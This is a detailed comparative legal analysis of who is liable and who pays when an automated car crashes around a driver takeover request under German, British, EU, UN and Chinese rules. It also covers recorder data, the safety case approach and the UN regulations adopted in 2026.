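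The Department for Transport expects this responsibility to last for the life of the vehicle. An ASDE would need enough money to keep updating the software, respond to the regulator and pay any penalties, though it might rely partly on insurance or an overdraft. To prove its competence, it might have to submit a safety management system that defines who is responsible for what.

If an automated car runs a red light, the ASDE is not prosecuted for the traffic offence as a driver would be. The Law Commissions wanted the regulator to deal with such cases and to focus on finding out what happened and preventing a repeat. The regulator can issue a compliance notice, a redress notice or a fine. The Secretary of State can also vary, suspend or withdraw the authorisation against the ASDE's wishes if the car has committed a traffic infraction, breached a requirement or no longer passes the self-driving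 test everywhere it is authorised to drive. The Secretary of State can suspend the authorisation on suspicion alone while investigating.

A single infraction is therefore enough to justify withdrawal, even though the self-driving test tolerates a low risk of infractions. The power is discretionary, and nobody is likely to withdraw a whole model from the road because one car briefly exceeded a speed limit. Suspension would still be a powerful threat because it could affect every car of that type. The people at the wheel would become ordinary drivers again, though section 51 protects anyone who could not reasonably have known about the change.

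Criminal penalties apply mainly to dishonesty and secrecy. It is an offence to give the government false or misleading safety information, or to fail to provide information it requires, and the maximum sentence is five years. This rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Senior managers who consent to the basic offence are also guilty of it, as is the person the company nominated as responsible for the information, unless that person took all reasonable precautions. These provisions may do more than a fine to deter a company from overstating how reliably its customers take over.

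### What is in force in December 2026

Only peripheral parts of the Act apply so far. The first took effect in January 2026 and extended existing offences of tampering with vehicles and fitting unsuitable parts to cover software, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services followed in May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not market a car to British customers using terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" unless the government has authorised or listed it, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

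Sections 7 and 46 to 49 are not yet in force. No car has been authorised, because the power to authorise one is not yet in force either. The law firm CMS, in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, expects full implementation, including authorisation, in the second half of 2027. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 provides for a separate list of cars that can safely drive themselves, which determines when an insurer must pay for a crash. No car appears to be on that list, and listing a car would not make anyone a user-in-charge. For now, a person using an ALKS in Britain would have no immunity under the 2024 Act.

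The government has not yet proposed a length for the transition period. In its call for evidence, which ran from December 2025 to March 2026, it asked whether to set a minimum, as Regulation 157 does, and how long it should be. It also asked whether the demand should vary with the situation or the user, and whether all makes of car should present it in a standard way, which would help people who switch between cars. According to Simmons & Simmons, the government had not published its response by late July. TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* reported plans for a further consultation on the drafted framework in the second half of 2026, but this does not seem to have started.

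The government has made more progress on the statement of safety principles, which both Houses of Parliament must approve before it can authorise any car. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 with its *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), which closed in September. The Act requires the principles to aim for a level of safety equal to or higher than that of careful and competent human drivers, and the department proposes a level "equivalent" to theirs. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence considered this unambitious. The department replied that careful and competent drivers are already safer than average drivers, who include the distracted and the drunk. It added that nobody has defined a higher standard and that the UN rules use the same benchmark.

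It supports its case with figures from the American robotaxi company Waymo, whose cars had 85% fewer serious injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. Those cars had nobody at the wheel, so the figures do not measure the safety of takeovers. According to the consultation document, the draft principles also leave out the safety of handing control back to a user-in-charge, which the government intends to address elsewhere in the framework. The new pilot scheme for taxi and bus services is unlikely to provide much evidence on this, since such services are mostly meant to run without a user-in-charge.

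## Who answers for a crash at each moment of a handoff

Suppose an ALKS car is driving itself along a motorway at 110 km/h while the person at the wheel reads on the built-in display. At second 0 the system issues a transition demand. Consider five possible crashes, each of which injures someone in another vehicle:

- Twenty seconds before the demand, the car fails to brake and hits the end of a queue.
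- Five seconds into the demand, the car hits a queue while the person is still reading.
- At 10.5 seconds, half a second after the transition period ends, the car hits a queue. The person has not taken over.
- At 15 seconds, the car is braking to a stop in its lane and a car behind runs into it.
- In another version of events, the person takes over at second 6 and hits a queue at second 8.

For Great Britain, assume that the 2024 Act is fully in force and that the car has an authorisation with a ten-second transition period.

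### Who may face prosecution

| Crash | Germany: the driver | Great Britain: the user-in-charge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds before the demand | Only if they missed an obvious reason to take over, or were not ready to perceive one | Immune |
| 5 seconds into the demand | If they delayed culpably and a prompt takeover would have prevented the crash | Immune |
| Half a second after the period ends | Same test | No longer immune, unless the car failed to deal safely with the missed takeover |
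| During the automatic stop | Same test | Same as above |
| 2 seconds after takeover | If they delayed culpably or drove carelessly | Immune if the system caused the crash and a careful driver could not have avoided it |

The two countries differ most over a crash five seconds into the handoff, when only the German driver risks prosecution for finishing the page before responding. A conviction for injuring someone would still be difficult. The average takeover in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected took 2.7 seconds, so even a prompt driver would have had little more than two seconds left to notice the queue and brake.

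The German driver is also protected in the crash before the demand if their breach of duty did not cause it. A driver who had fallen asleep breached their duties, but the sleep did not cause the crash if a driver who was awake but reading would also have missed the queue.

The British position at 10.5 seconds is less harsh than the table suggests. The user has lost immunity, but has had only half a second since then to do anything wrong. Prosecutors would have to blame the user for doing nothing in the previous ten seconds, while still immune, and the Act does not specify whether they can. They have a better case if the crash happens at second 15, because the user has had five more seconds to respond. In both countries, the driver of the car behind may also be to blame for that later crash.

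The wording of the 2024 Act creates a problem when the crash comes after the takeover. Section 47, in *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, extends the immunity to consequences of the system's driving that appear after the user has taken control. But section 48(1) removes the immunity for any act after the transition period has ended. A user who takes over at second 6 and crashes at second 8 is still within the ten-second transition period. On a literal reading, a user who takes over at second 9 and crashes at second 11 has lost the immunity, despite inheriting the same dangerous situation and having the same two seconds to deal with it.

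A court might well avoid this result by treating the period as irrelevant once the user has taken over in time. The user could also argue that they did not drive carelessly, but that would not help with an offence such as speeding, which does not depend on carelessness.

In Britain, the company, as the ASDE, faces regulatory penalties instead of prosecution for the traffic offence. German criminal law applies only to individuals, so prosecutors would need to find an engineer or manager whose own negligence led to the crash. The motoring club ACE (2023) asked who would answer for offences committed by an AI or an autonomous vehicle, and there may be nobody who does if the crash happens before the takeover demand.

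### Who pays the victim in Germany

The victim's compensation depends much less on when the crash happens. Section 7 of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 1909) requires the keeper to pay for death, injury or property damage caused by the operation of the car, even if nobody was at fault, except in cases of force majeure. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, technical defects and errors by the car's automation do not normally count as force majeure, because they are part of the risk of running a car.

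Section 18 makes the driver liable too, unless they prove that the damage was not their fault. This applies to someone using an automated system, since German law still regards them as the driver. In the crash before the takeover demand, they could prove this by showing that the system was driving, that it had not asked them to take over and that nothing obvious was wrong.

In practice the victim can claim directly from the car's liability insurer, which normally covers both keeper and driver. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, this allows quick compensation regardless of technical questions or long disputes over fault.

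Section 12 limits the keeper's liability. The caps are twice as high if the damage results from the use of an automated driving function.

| Damage from one event | Ordinary driving | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death and injury, all victims together | €5 million | €10 million |
| Property | €1 million | €2 million |

It is unclear which cap applies to a crash two seconds after a takeover. Suppose several people have injury claims worth €8 million in total. If the system brought the car too close to the queue, the damage arguably results from the system's use, in which case the higher cap applies and the victims can recover the full amount. If the driver steered badly, the lower cap applies and each victim receives five-eighths of their claim. The caps limit only liability under the Road Traffic Act. Victims who can prove that the driver was negligent may claim the rest under the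 general law, so the lower cap hurts victims most when they cannot prove anyone's negligence.

Both cars contribute to the crash during the automatic stop. An injured passenger in the car behind can claim against either keeper, and section 17 then divides the cost between the keepers according to how far each car caused the damage. A keeper can avoid a share if the accident was unavoidable, but not if it resulted from a defect in the car or a failure of its equipment. The keeper and the driver must also have taken every care that the circumstances required, so the keeper loses this defence if the driver ignored the demand to take over.

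### Who pays the victim in Great Britain

Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer is liable if an automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim does not have to prove that the user or the manufacturer was at fault. Gardner, in *Automated Vehicles Act*, a commentary for the law firm Shoosmiths, writes that the insurer pays first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible, probably the ASDE in many cases.

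The insurer's duty clearly covers the crashes before and during the transition period, because the car is driving itself. Whether it covers later crashes is less clear. In 2021 the Department for Transport argued that a car no longer counts as driving itself once a transition demand has timed out. If a court adopted that view for the 2018 Act, a victim injured at 10.5 or 15 seconds would have to prove that somebody was negligent. Ordinary motor insurance would pay for the user's negligence, but a user who had suffered a stroke would not have been negligent.

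That would be a poor result, since the victim's position would worsen just when the car became most dangerous. The better reading is that the car is still driving itself until somebody takes control or it stops, because the system is steering and braking. This applies whether or not the user has immunity under criminal law.

When a crash follows a takeover, the insurer's liability depends on whether the law requires the car to be driving itself when the accident happens or only requires the system to have caused it. If the system handed over control two seconds before the car would reach queuing traffic, there is a good argument that the system caused the accident and that the insurer should pay without proof of the user's fault. Otherwise the victim would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

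| Crash | Who pays first in Germany | Who pays first in Great Britain | Against whom the insurer may then claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds before the demand | The car's insurer | The car's insurer, under the 2018 Act | Manufacturer or ASDE |
| 5 seconds into the demand | The car's insurer | The car's insurer, under the 2018 Act | Manufacturer or ASDE |
| Half a second after the period ends | The car's insurer | The car's insurer, probably under the 2018 Act | Manufacturer or ASDE |
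| During the automatic stop | The insurer of either car | The insurer of either car, depending on cause and fault | The other car's insurer, and the manufacturer or ASDE if the system failed |
| 2 seconds after takeover | The car's insurer | The car's insurer, on a basis that depends on the cause | Manufacturer or ASDE if the system caused the crash |

### Claims against the manufacturer

When insurers in Germany try to recover what they have paid, their claims take a long time and often fail, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste report, because software errors are hard to prove and claimants have limited access to the system's data. They regard the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as one of the largest unsolved problems for the spread of self-driving cars.

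The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, should help. Like the previous directive, it makes a manufacturer liable for harm from a defective product without proof of negligence, but it expressly defines software as a product. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the previous directive covered software. The new one also eases the burden of proof where technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove.

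The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to change their own laws. The German parliament was due to vote on its implementing law on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*), and a press release from the governing coalition reported that the law passed that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), the German rules explicitly cover apps, software and AI systems. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026).

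The new regime covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The Mercedes and BMW models already on German roads with Level 3 systems therefore remain under the old rules. Neither company offers such a system in its revised flagship, so the Directive may apply to few Level 3 cars at first. It could be unclear whether an older car counts as a new product after a large software update.

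Januschewsky notes that a manufacturer can also be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update, for as long as it controls the software. If an update makes the system slower to recognise queues, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by pointing out that the car was sound when it left the factory.

A manufacturer is liable for a crash only if its product was defective. In the crash five seconds into the demand, the claimant would probably argue that the car should have braked for the queue by itself, because Regulation 157 requires an active system to stop behind a blocked lane. The driver's slow response hardly matters to that argument. In the crash during the automatic stop, the car may have worked as designed. The claimant would then have to argue that the design itself was defective, for instance because the car stopped in its lane next to an empty hard shoulder.

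The Directive does not apply in Great Britain, where an insurer would have to rely on negligence, its contracts or older product liability legislation.

### What the recorder stores

Most of these claims depend on who was driving and when that changed. The United Nations text of Regulation 157 lists the events that the car's recorder, the DSSAD, must log. Among them are

- the activation and deactivation of the system,
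- every transition demand and the reason for it,
- the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre,
- the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre,
- severe failures, and
- detected collisions.

For each event, the recorder stores a code, the date, the time and the reason, if there is one. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version running at that moment, which would help them link a crash to a recent update.

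The data must survive a crash as severe as those in the UN's standard impact tests, and investigators must be able to retrieve it even if the car has lost power. When the memory is full, new entries replace the oldest. A note in the regulation mentions a proposal to require space for 2,500 timestamps, which would cover roughly six months of use.

Many cars also carry an event data recorder (EDR), which stores information such as speed and braking just before a crash. Investigators must be able to read the DSSAD events from the last 30 seconds together with the EDR data. If there were no DSSAD events in that time, as could happen in the crash before the demand, they must at least be able to read the latest activation or deactivation since the car was switched on, which is enough to show that the system was driving.

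German law has its own recording rule. Section 63a of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* requires the car to store its position and the time, both from satellite navigation, whenever

- control passes between driver and system,
- the system asks the driver to take over, or
- a technical fault occurs in the system.

Regulation 157 requires the car to record collisions and automatic stops, which section 63a does not. However, the DSSAD does not have to record the car's position with each event.

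After an accident, the keeper must have the data given to anyone who needs it for a legal claim. The police and other authorities may also obtain it when they investigate traffic offences. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the car was in an accident. Since section 15 normally gives victims two months to report the accident to the person liable, the record should still exist when they make a claim.

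It is less certain how they would get the data. The motoring club ADAC, in *Fahrmodusspeicher für automatisierte Fahrfunktionen*, points out that the rules don't settle where the data should be kept or how those entitled to it can get it. Section 63b lets the transport ministry regulate the storage medium and its location. At a German traffic law conference in January 2018, a representative of the insurer Allianz called for a trustee to hold all car data, according to Hoeren's *Ein Treuhandmodell für Autodaten*. Insurers have an obvious interest in such access, but a trustee would also spare victims from having to ask the manufacturer for evidence against itself.

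In Britain, Gardner expects insurers to use data from the car to check that it was driving itself, and investigators to compare response times with the transition period. Regulations still have to specify which data companies must share and when.

### What one-second timestamps can settle

The DSSAD records time in whole seconds, with a permitted error of one second in either direction. Suppose investigators find these entries after the crash at 10.5 seconds:

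| Recorded time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:03:20 | Transition demand |
| 14:03:30 | Minimum risk manoeuvre starts |
| 14:03:30 | Collision |

The recorded interval between the demand and the collision is ten seconds, but each recorded time could be off by a second in either direction, so the true interval is between 8 and 12 seconds. If one clock recorded both times and was wrong by a constant amount, that error cancels out, and rounding to whole seconds leaves a range of 9 to 11 seconds. In either case, the crash could have happened before or after the tenth second, when a British user would lose their immunity.

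If the system worked as required, the order of events shows that the collision came more than ten seconds after the demand. Regulation 157 allows several events to share a timestamp, but the data must then indicate which came first. Here the minimum risk manoeuvre started before the collision. The manoeuvre may not start until at least ten seconds after the demand unless there is a severe failure, which the recorder would have logged separately.

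If the collision were recorded before the start of the manoeuvre, the user would have a good argument that the transition period was still running. The argument would not be conclusive, because the list of events has no entry for the end of the period, and the car might have started the manoeuvre a moment after the period ended.

The order of events helps less when the crash comes after the takeover. Suppose the recorder shows that the driver switched the system off by steering at 14:03:26 and that the collision came at 14:03:28. The order proves that the driver was in control when the car hit the queue, but it isn't enough to establish whether they could have avoided the crash, because the true gap between the two events could be anywhere from zero to four seconds.

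A driver with four seconds could react in one and brake at 8 m/s² for the other three, slowing from 110 km/h to about 24 km/h. A driver with almost no time could do nothing, yet the recorded times could be the same in both cases. Investigators would need the EDR's speed and braking data, camera footage or tyre marks to tell them apart.

The positions that German law requires cars to record may be more useful than the clock. At 110 km/h a car covers about 31 metres a second, so it travels 183 metres in the six seconds between the demand and the takeover. An error of up to 5 metres in each recorded position would change that distance by at most 10 metres, or a third of a second of travel. Investigators could time the collision the same way, because they know where it happened. This works only if they know the car's speed throughout, and satellite positions can be much less accurate beside tall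 buildings or unavailable in tunnels.

No such calculation can settle whether the driver was to blame for a delay. The DSSAD does not have to record when the driver looked up, whether they were holding something or when the warning escalated. Its data may show that a driver took six seconds to respond, but not whether they spent that time clearing their lap or finishing an article.

### Who loses when the record is unclear

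An inconclusive record has different consequences depending on who has to prove what.

| Case | Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|
| German prosecution of the driver | The prosecution |
| German claim against the keeper | Nobody, since the keeper pays regardless of fault |
| German claim against the driver under section 18 | The driver |
| British prosecution, where the user argues that the transition period had not ended | The user |
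| British prosecution, where the user produces evidence that the car failed to deal safely with the missed takeover | The prosecution |

The British cases differ because section 51 of the 2024 Act requires a person who relies on the immunity to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the relevant time and that section 48(1) does not apply. Proving the second point usually means showing that the car had issued no proper demand or that the transition period had not ended. A defendant who bears a burden of proof normally has to show only that something is more likely than not. A record that is equally consistent with 9.5 and 10.5 seconds does not meet that standard, so the user has no immunity.

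A user who says that the car failed to deal safely with the missed takeover has an easier task, because they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the car did not fail in this way. A defence lawyer who could make either argument would therefore rather argue about the car's braking than about a half-second difference in timing.

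Even when the immunity no longer applies, the prosecution must still prove the offence, including any carelessness. But the user is least able to examine the car's data, and it seems unfair for uncertainty in a recorder they did not design to count against them. The government could reduce the problem by requiring the recorder to log the end of the transition period. The United Nations rule on the order of events would then settle most cases.

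### The driver as a moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers. A driver who gets a few seconds to take over from a failing system seems to fit this description well.

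The Bundesrat similarly complained, in an opinion that the Bundestag printed with Germany's 2017 bill, that the law shifted the remaining risks "to a high degree" onto the driver. Parliament then gave drivers the right to look away, which partly answers the complaint. ADAC still insists that people should answer only for their own culpable behaviour.

German criminal law already follows that principle, at least formally. But a court judges the driver's delay afterwards, when everyone knows there was a queue ahead. A six-second delay may look like an obvious failure in the courtroom, even though the driver had no idea why they had to take over.

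The charge is weaker for compensation. Section 18 presumes that the driver was at fault, but the insurer normally pays, and the victim can claim against the keeper without blaming the driver. If the insurer cannot recover the money from the manufacturer, the cost of a system's failure tends to stay with the insurer and, through premiums, with car owners. The way compensation is paid can therefore protect the technology as Elish describes, even when no individual takes the blame.

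German rules protect an injured driver poorly. Under section 8 of the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, the keeper is not strictly liable to people who were involved in operating the car. That probably includes someone reading at the wheel, because they are still legally the driver. If the system drives into a queue without warning, the people in the other cars can claim from the insurer straight away, but the driver may have to prove a product defect. The British 2018 Act protects the driver better, because the insurer is also liable to an insured person in the car.

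German law is more lenient towards the technical supervisor of a driverless vehicle than towards a driver. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the presumption of fault does not apply to the supervisor, so a victim must prove that the supervisor culpably broke a duty. This makes sense for someone who approves manoeuvres from a distance, but a driver whose car crashes before the takeover demand has no more influence on the system and still has to disprove fault.

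The UK Act comes closest to deliberately addressing Elish's concern, because its immunity lasts until the transition period ends. Subject to the awkward wording of section 48(1), the immunity also covers a crash that the human inherits from the system shortly after taking over.

After the period ends, the person is protected only if they can show that the car failed. This is reasonable for a user who deliberately ignored the demand, because they had a real choice and made a dangerous one. The criticism is stronger when the user fell asleep because the system made driving monotonous, or did not know that this car allowed 10 seconds instead of 20. They did something wrong or made a mistake, but the manufacturer chose a design that depended on them not doing so.

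The recorder could add to the imbalance in both countries. It must log when the system requested a takeover and how the driver responded, but it need not log what the sensors detected or missed. The record will therefore show clearly that a driver reacted late, but if the system failed to recognise a queue, it may show only a collision with no emergency manoeuvre before it. Investigators should treat the missing manoeuvre as evidence too. Otherwise the driver who reacted after six seconds will appear to have caused a crash that the car should have prevented on its own.

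## Rules that require a safety case instead of fixed times

Regulation 157 sets a minimum waiting time of ten seconds for one kind of system. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 cover everything from motorway features to driverless shuttles, and no single time would suit all of these systems. The rules instead require each manufacturer to justify its design in a safety case, as the Law Commissions recommended for the British transition period.

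### Two texts and their legal status

On 24 June 2026 twelve parties to the 1998 agreement, including China, the European Union, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, established Global Technical Regulation No. 26 by consensus. Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each party is now expected to start incorporating all or part of the text into its own law. A party that decides it cannot must notify the World Forum in writing and explain why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety agency.

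Regulation 185 contains matching technical requirements for countries that use type approval. It is still a draft, so no manufacturer can yet obtain an approval under it. The UN Secretary-General notified the parties to the 1958 Agreement of it on 30 July 2026, and they have until 30 January 2027 to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force that day, according to the United Nations (2026). It will not bind countries that object, and countries that accept it can start applying it later.

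A guidance document will explain how to interpret both texts without adding new obligations. The World Forum may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Authorities may therefore have only a draft to guide them during the first few weeks of applying Regulation 185.

The rules distinguish between features that need a fallback user, called ADSF-1, and features that do not, called ADSF-2. An ALKS would be an ADSF-1.

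### What a safety case has to prove

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. The manufacturer must use it to show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that Japan's representative told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

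A manufacturer might claim that 12 seconds is long enough for users to take over from its motorway feature. To support this, it could argue that the system always recognises the need for a takeover at least 12 seconds ahead, that people notice the request even while reading, and that the car stops safely if they do not respond. Each point needs its own evidence, such as sensor tests, experiments with users and trials of the automatic stop. If the sensors sometimes give only eight seconds' warning, the claim fails, even though 12 seconds is longer than the minimum in Regulation 157.

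The type approval authority judges the safety case under Regulation 185, while the assessor under the Global Technical Regulation depends on the country. The manufacturer's safety management system (its procedures for finding and controlling risks throughout the driving system's life) must also pass an audit. The assessor can then check the manufacturer's claims with its own tests. According to a European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these tests may include simulations and may take place inside, at the edge of or outside the conditions the driving system is designed for.

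The most important evidence for a takeover time comes from tests with people. The Commission proposed that participants should reflect the range of likely users, not just engineers. It also wanted to encourage manufacturers to explain how they calculated the number of participants, but its proposed guidance on testing the fallback response dropped an earlier reference to user numbers and statistical methods.

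That omission could matter because, if 30 people take part and all take over in time, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 people with no failures. An authority that does not ask for this calculation could accept a time that leaves thousands of takeover requests unanswered once the car is on sale.

### The handoff compared with Regulation 157

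The new rules treat the handoff as a "deactivation procedure", which either the system or the user can start. In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) proposed several changes to this procedure. The summaries at GlobalAutoRegs indicate what the adopted text leaves open.

| Step | Regulation 157 | New rules for an ADSF-1 | Proposed change |
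|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | Two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds | The system assesses whether the user is available | None for ADSF-1 |
| Request | Visual signal plus a sound or haptic signal, escalating within four seconds | Apparently no detailed rule on signals or escalation | Visual signal plus a sound or haptic signal, escalating if the user does not respond within "an expected time" |
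| The car's own entertainment | Stops when the demand starts | Apparently no rule that it must stop at the start | Stops when the procedure starts |
| Minimum time | Normally ten seconds | Apparently none in seconds | None in seconds |
| Confirmation | Hands on the wheel and attention to the road, or a deliberate input | Contact with the wheel and gaze towards the relevant area | In a position to use the controls, gaze towards several areas if appropriate, and a suitable response |
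| No takeover | Minimum risk manoeuvre | Fallback to a mitigated risk condition | An explicit duty to fall back when the time runs out |

The proposals and the summaries of earlier amendments refer to the "time available for transition" and give no minimum number of seconds. This time apparently depends on the system and the situation, and the manufacturer would have to show in its safety case that it is long enough.

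Canada and its partners point out that the adopted text does not clearly define when a deactivation procedure started by the system begins, so it is unclear how much time the user gets. Suppose a car tells the user that they will have to drive in a minute, then asks them to take over with six seconds left. A manufacturer could describe this as 60 seconds' notice. Under the proposal, an advance notice would not start the procedure, so only the six seconds would count. Advance notices would still be useful because they give people time to finish what they are doing.

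The rules on confirmation are stricter than Regulation 157 in that the user has to touch the wheel and look at the "driving task relevant area", but they are looser about where the user may look. Guidance wording that the drafting group accepted in spring 2026 includes the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display in this area. Depending on the feature and the situation, a look at just one of them may be enough. Someone who takes the wheel and glances at the speedometer might therefore pass, though Regulation 157 does not list such a glance among its signs of attention. The proposed requirement for a suitable response would make a meaningless glance less likely to count.

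Canada and its partners also want the system to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over, and to increase it again if the car becomes unsafe. This should help drivers whose steering is still unsteady, like those in the Leeds simulator, but it would also make it harder to establish who was driving. The British immunity, for example, applies to someone who is not controlling the car, and it is unclear whether a person doing half of the steering counts as controlling it. If the proposal is adopted, the recorder should log how control was shared, as well as when the system switched off.

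### The mitigated risk condition

A mitigated risk condition is the stopped state a car enters when it cannot or should not continue its journey. A British discussion paper lists reasons to bring a car to this state, including collisions, faults, the end of the system's permitted conditions and failed transitions to the fallback user. The paper leaves open how to define the condition and what the car must do after it stops.

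The manufacturer must describe the possible end states in its safety case. Canada suggested calling them "possible vehicle resting positions" and giving the examples of stopping in lane, on the shoulder or in a parking spot. A stop in a live lane therefore remains possible, as under Regulation 157. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) includes SAE International's proposed guidance that both types of feature must aim to stop in a safe location when they leave their permitted conditions.

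Canada and its partners also want an ADSF-1 to fall back without relying on the user if there is too little time for a transition. Otherwise, a system that detects a problem two seconds ahead might hand control to someone still looking at a screen. The adopted text is presumably not meant to allow this, but an explicit rule would remove the doubt.

The new rules do contain some figures. Amendments from May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), include a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table that refers to the fallback. Regulation 157 uses the same figure as its limit for normal braking. The amendments also specify that recorded images should cover the seven seconds before an event and the seven seconds after it. These images could show a queue that the system had failed to recognise, which the recorder in an ALKS does not have to do. If a crash came at the end of a ten-second takeover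 request, the images would not show the start of the request.

### Correcting the time after sale

Manufacturers must continuously monitor their systems' performance on the road and report the results, according to UN News (2026). This could reveal a badly chosen takeover time much faster than any experiment. If 10,000 cars each issue two takeover requests a week and 1% go unanswered, there will be 200 automatic stops in the first week. The manufacturer could then lengthen the time with a software update, and the authority could require this.

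The update works only if the system can recognise earlier that the user needs to take over. It can do this easily for a motorway exit that is on the map. For a load lying in the road, the manufacturer might have to improve the sensors, lower the speed or stop relying on the user.

Monitoring also depends on what manufacturers have to report. SAE International proposed guidance that would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity supports that conclusion. This is sensible for minor faults, but 200 stops a week might be judged harmless until a lorry hits one of the stopped cars. In July 2026 the drafters removed wording about the chosen stopping place from the guidance on failed fallbacks and postponed the question of what to do when that place contributes to a collision.

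The European Commission has tested possible warning signs on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832. These measures could identify people who take over and then drive too close to the car in front. They would not show how long people needed to take over, so manufacturers should also report the share of unanswered requests and the spread of response times.

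Even with good reporting, the first customers would discover that a takeover time was too short. A fixed minimum limits that risk before any data are available.

### Fixed numbers or a case for each system

The main practical advantage of a fixed time is that anyone can test it. A technical service can time ten seconds on a track, but two competent authorities may disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. The United Kingdom reported in September 2026 that Regulation 185 has no specific provisions for assessing some of its requirements. Because countries recognise each other's approvals, a weak safety case accepted by one lenient authority could also put cars on the road in many other countries.

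A common minimum time also helps people who switch between cars. Markus Schäpe of ADAC likewise did not want each manufacturer to choose its own figure. Canada, its partners and the ETSC want more detailed rules for the takeover request but have not proposed a minimum time.

The car industry favours the safety case, and its associations OICA and CLEPA told the World Forum that it ensures a high level of safety while leaving room for innovation. *UN Automated Driving Regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes a shift from prescriptive rules to a more flexible model based on outcomes. The Law Commissions, which do not share the industry's obvious interest in flexibility, also preferred a safety case to a single number, partly because driving conditions differ.

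A fixed time can also discourage manufacturers from asking whether it is long enough. Regulation 157 kept its ten-second rule when the maximum permitted speed rose from 60 to 130 km/h. A safety case written for 60 km/h would have needed new evidence for the higher speed.

A rule can set a fixed time and also require a safety case, and Regulation 157 already combines the two approaches to some extent by requiring "sufficient time" as well as ten seconds. The best solution for motorway features is probably a fixed minimum plus a safety case showing that the chosen time is adequate. The minimum would protect users from an overconfident manufacturer or a lenient authority, and the safety case would cover systems whose users need longer.

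### The proposal to fall back to assisted driving

In December 2025, Germany and the United Kingdom proposed letting an automated driving system fall back to assisted driving (Level 2), according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. Regulation 157 does not allow an automatic change to Level 2.

A reasonable argument for the proposal is that a driver who has just looked up from a book would have help with steering while getting used to the traffic. The danger is again that the driver might mistake assistance for automated driving and go back to the book. The change to assistance would be acceptable only after the driver had clearly taken over watching the road. If the driver has not responded at all, the car still has to stop.

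The rules adopted in June do not seem to include the proposal. By May 2026 the drafting group had listed transitions from automated to assisted driving as a topic for future work, and they were still listed in September. The group's successor is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the first draft amendments are due by January 2028 and the final ones by January 2029, so any change is probably still years away.

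### China's mandatory standard

China helped write the Global Technical Regulation and has issued its own mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, for cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. China published the standard on 30 July 2026, the same day as the notification of Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China's representative had told the UN working party in January that the national rules were based on the draft Global Technical Regulation but more detailed.

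If the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the car must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre. The standard is more specific than Regulation 157 about where the car should stop.

| | Regulation 157 | GB 44721-2026, Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to change lanes during the manoeuvre | Required only of systems designed for more than 60 km/h | Required |
| Where the car should stop | Wherever the risk is lowest, including its own lane | At the roadside without obstructing traffic, or at least in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe |
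| Takeover during the manoeuvre | Possible | Possible |
| Using the system again | After switching the car off and on | After restarting the powertrain |

The Chinese standard thus comes closer to the "safe harbour" that British insurers demanded in 2021. It is less clear about what a car without a severe failure should do on a road with nowhere to stop at the side. Regulation 157 handles this case better, because it lets the system compare the risks of all the available stopping places.

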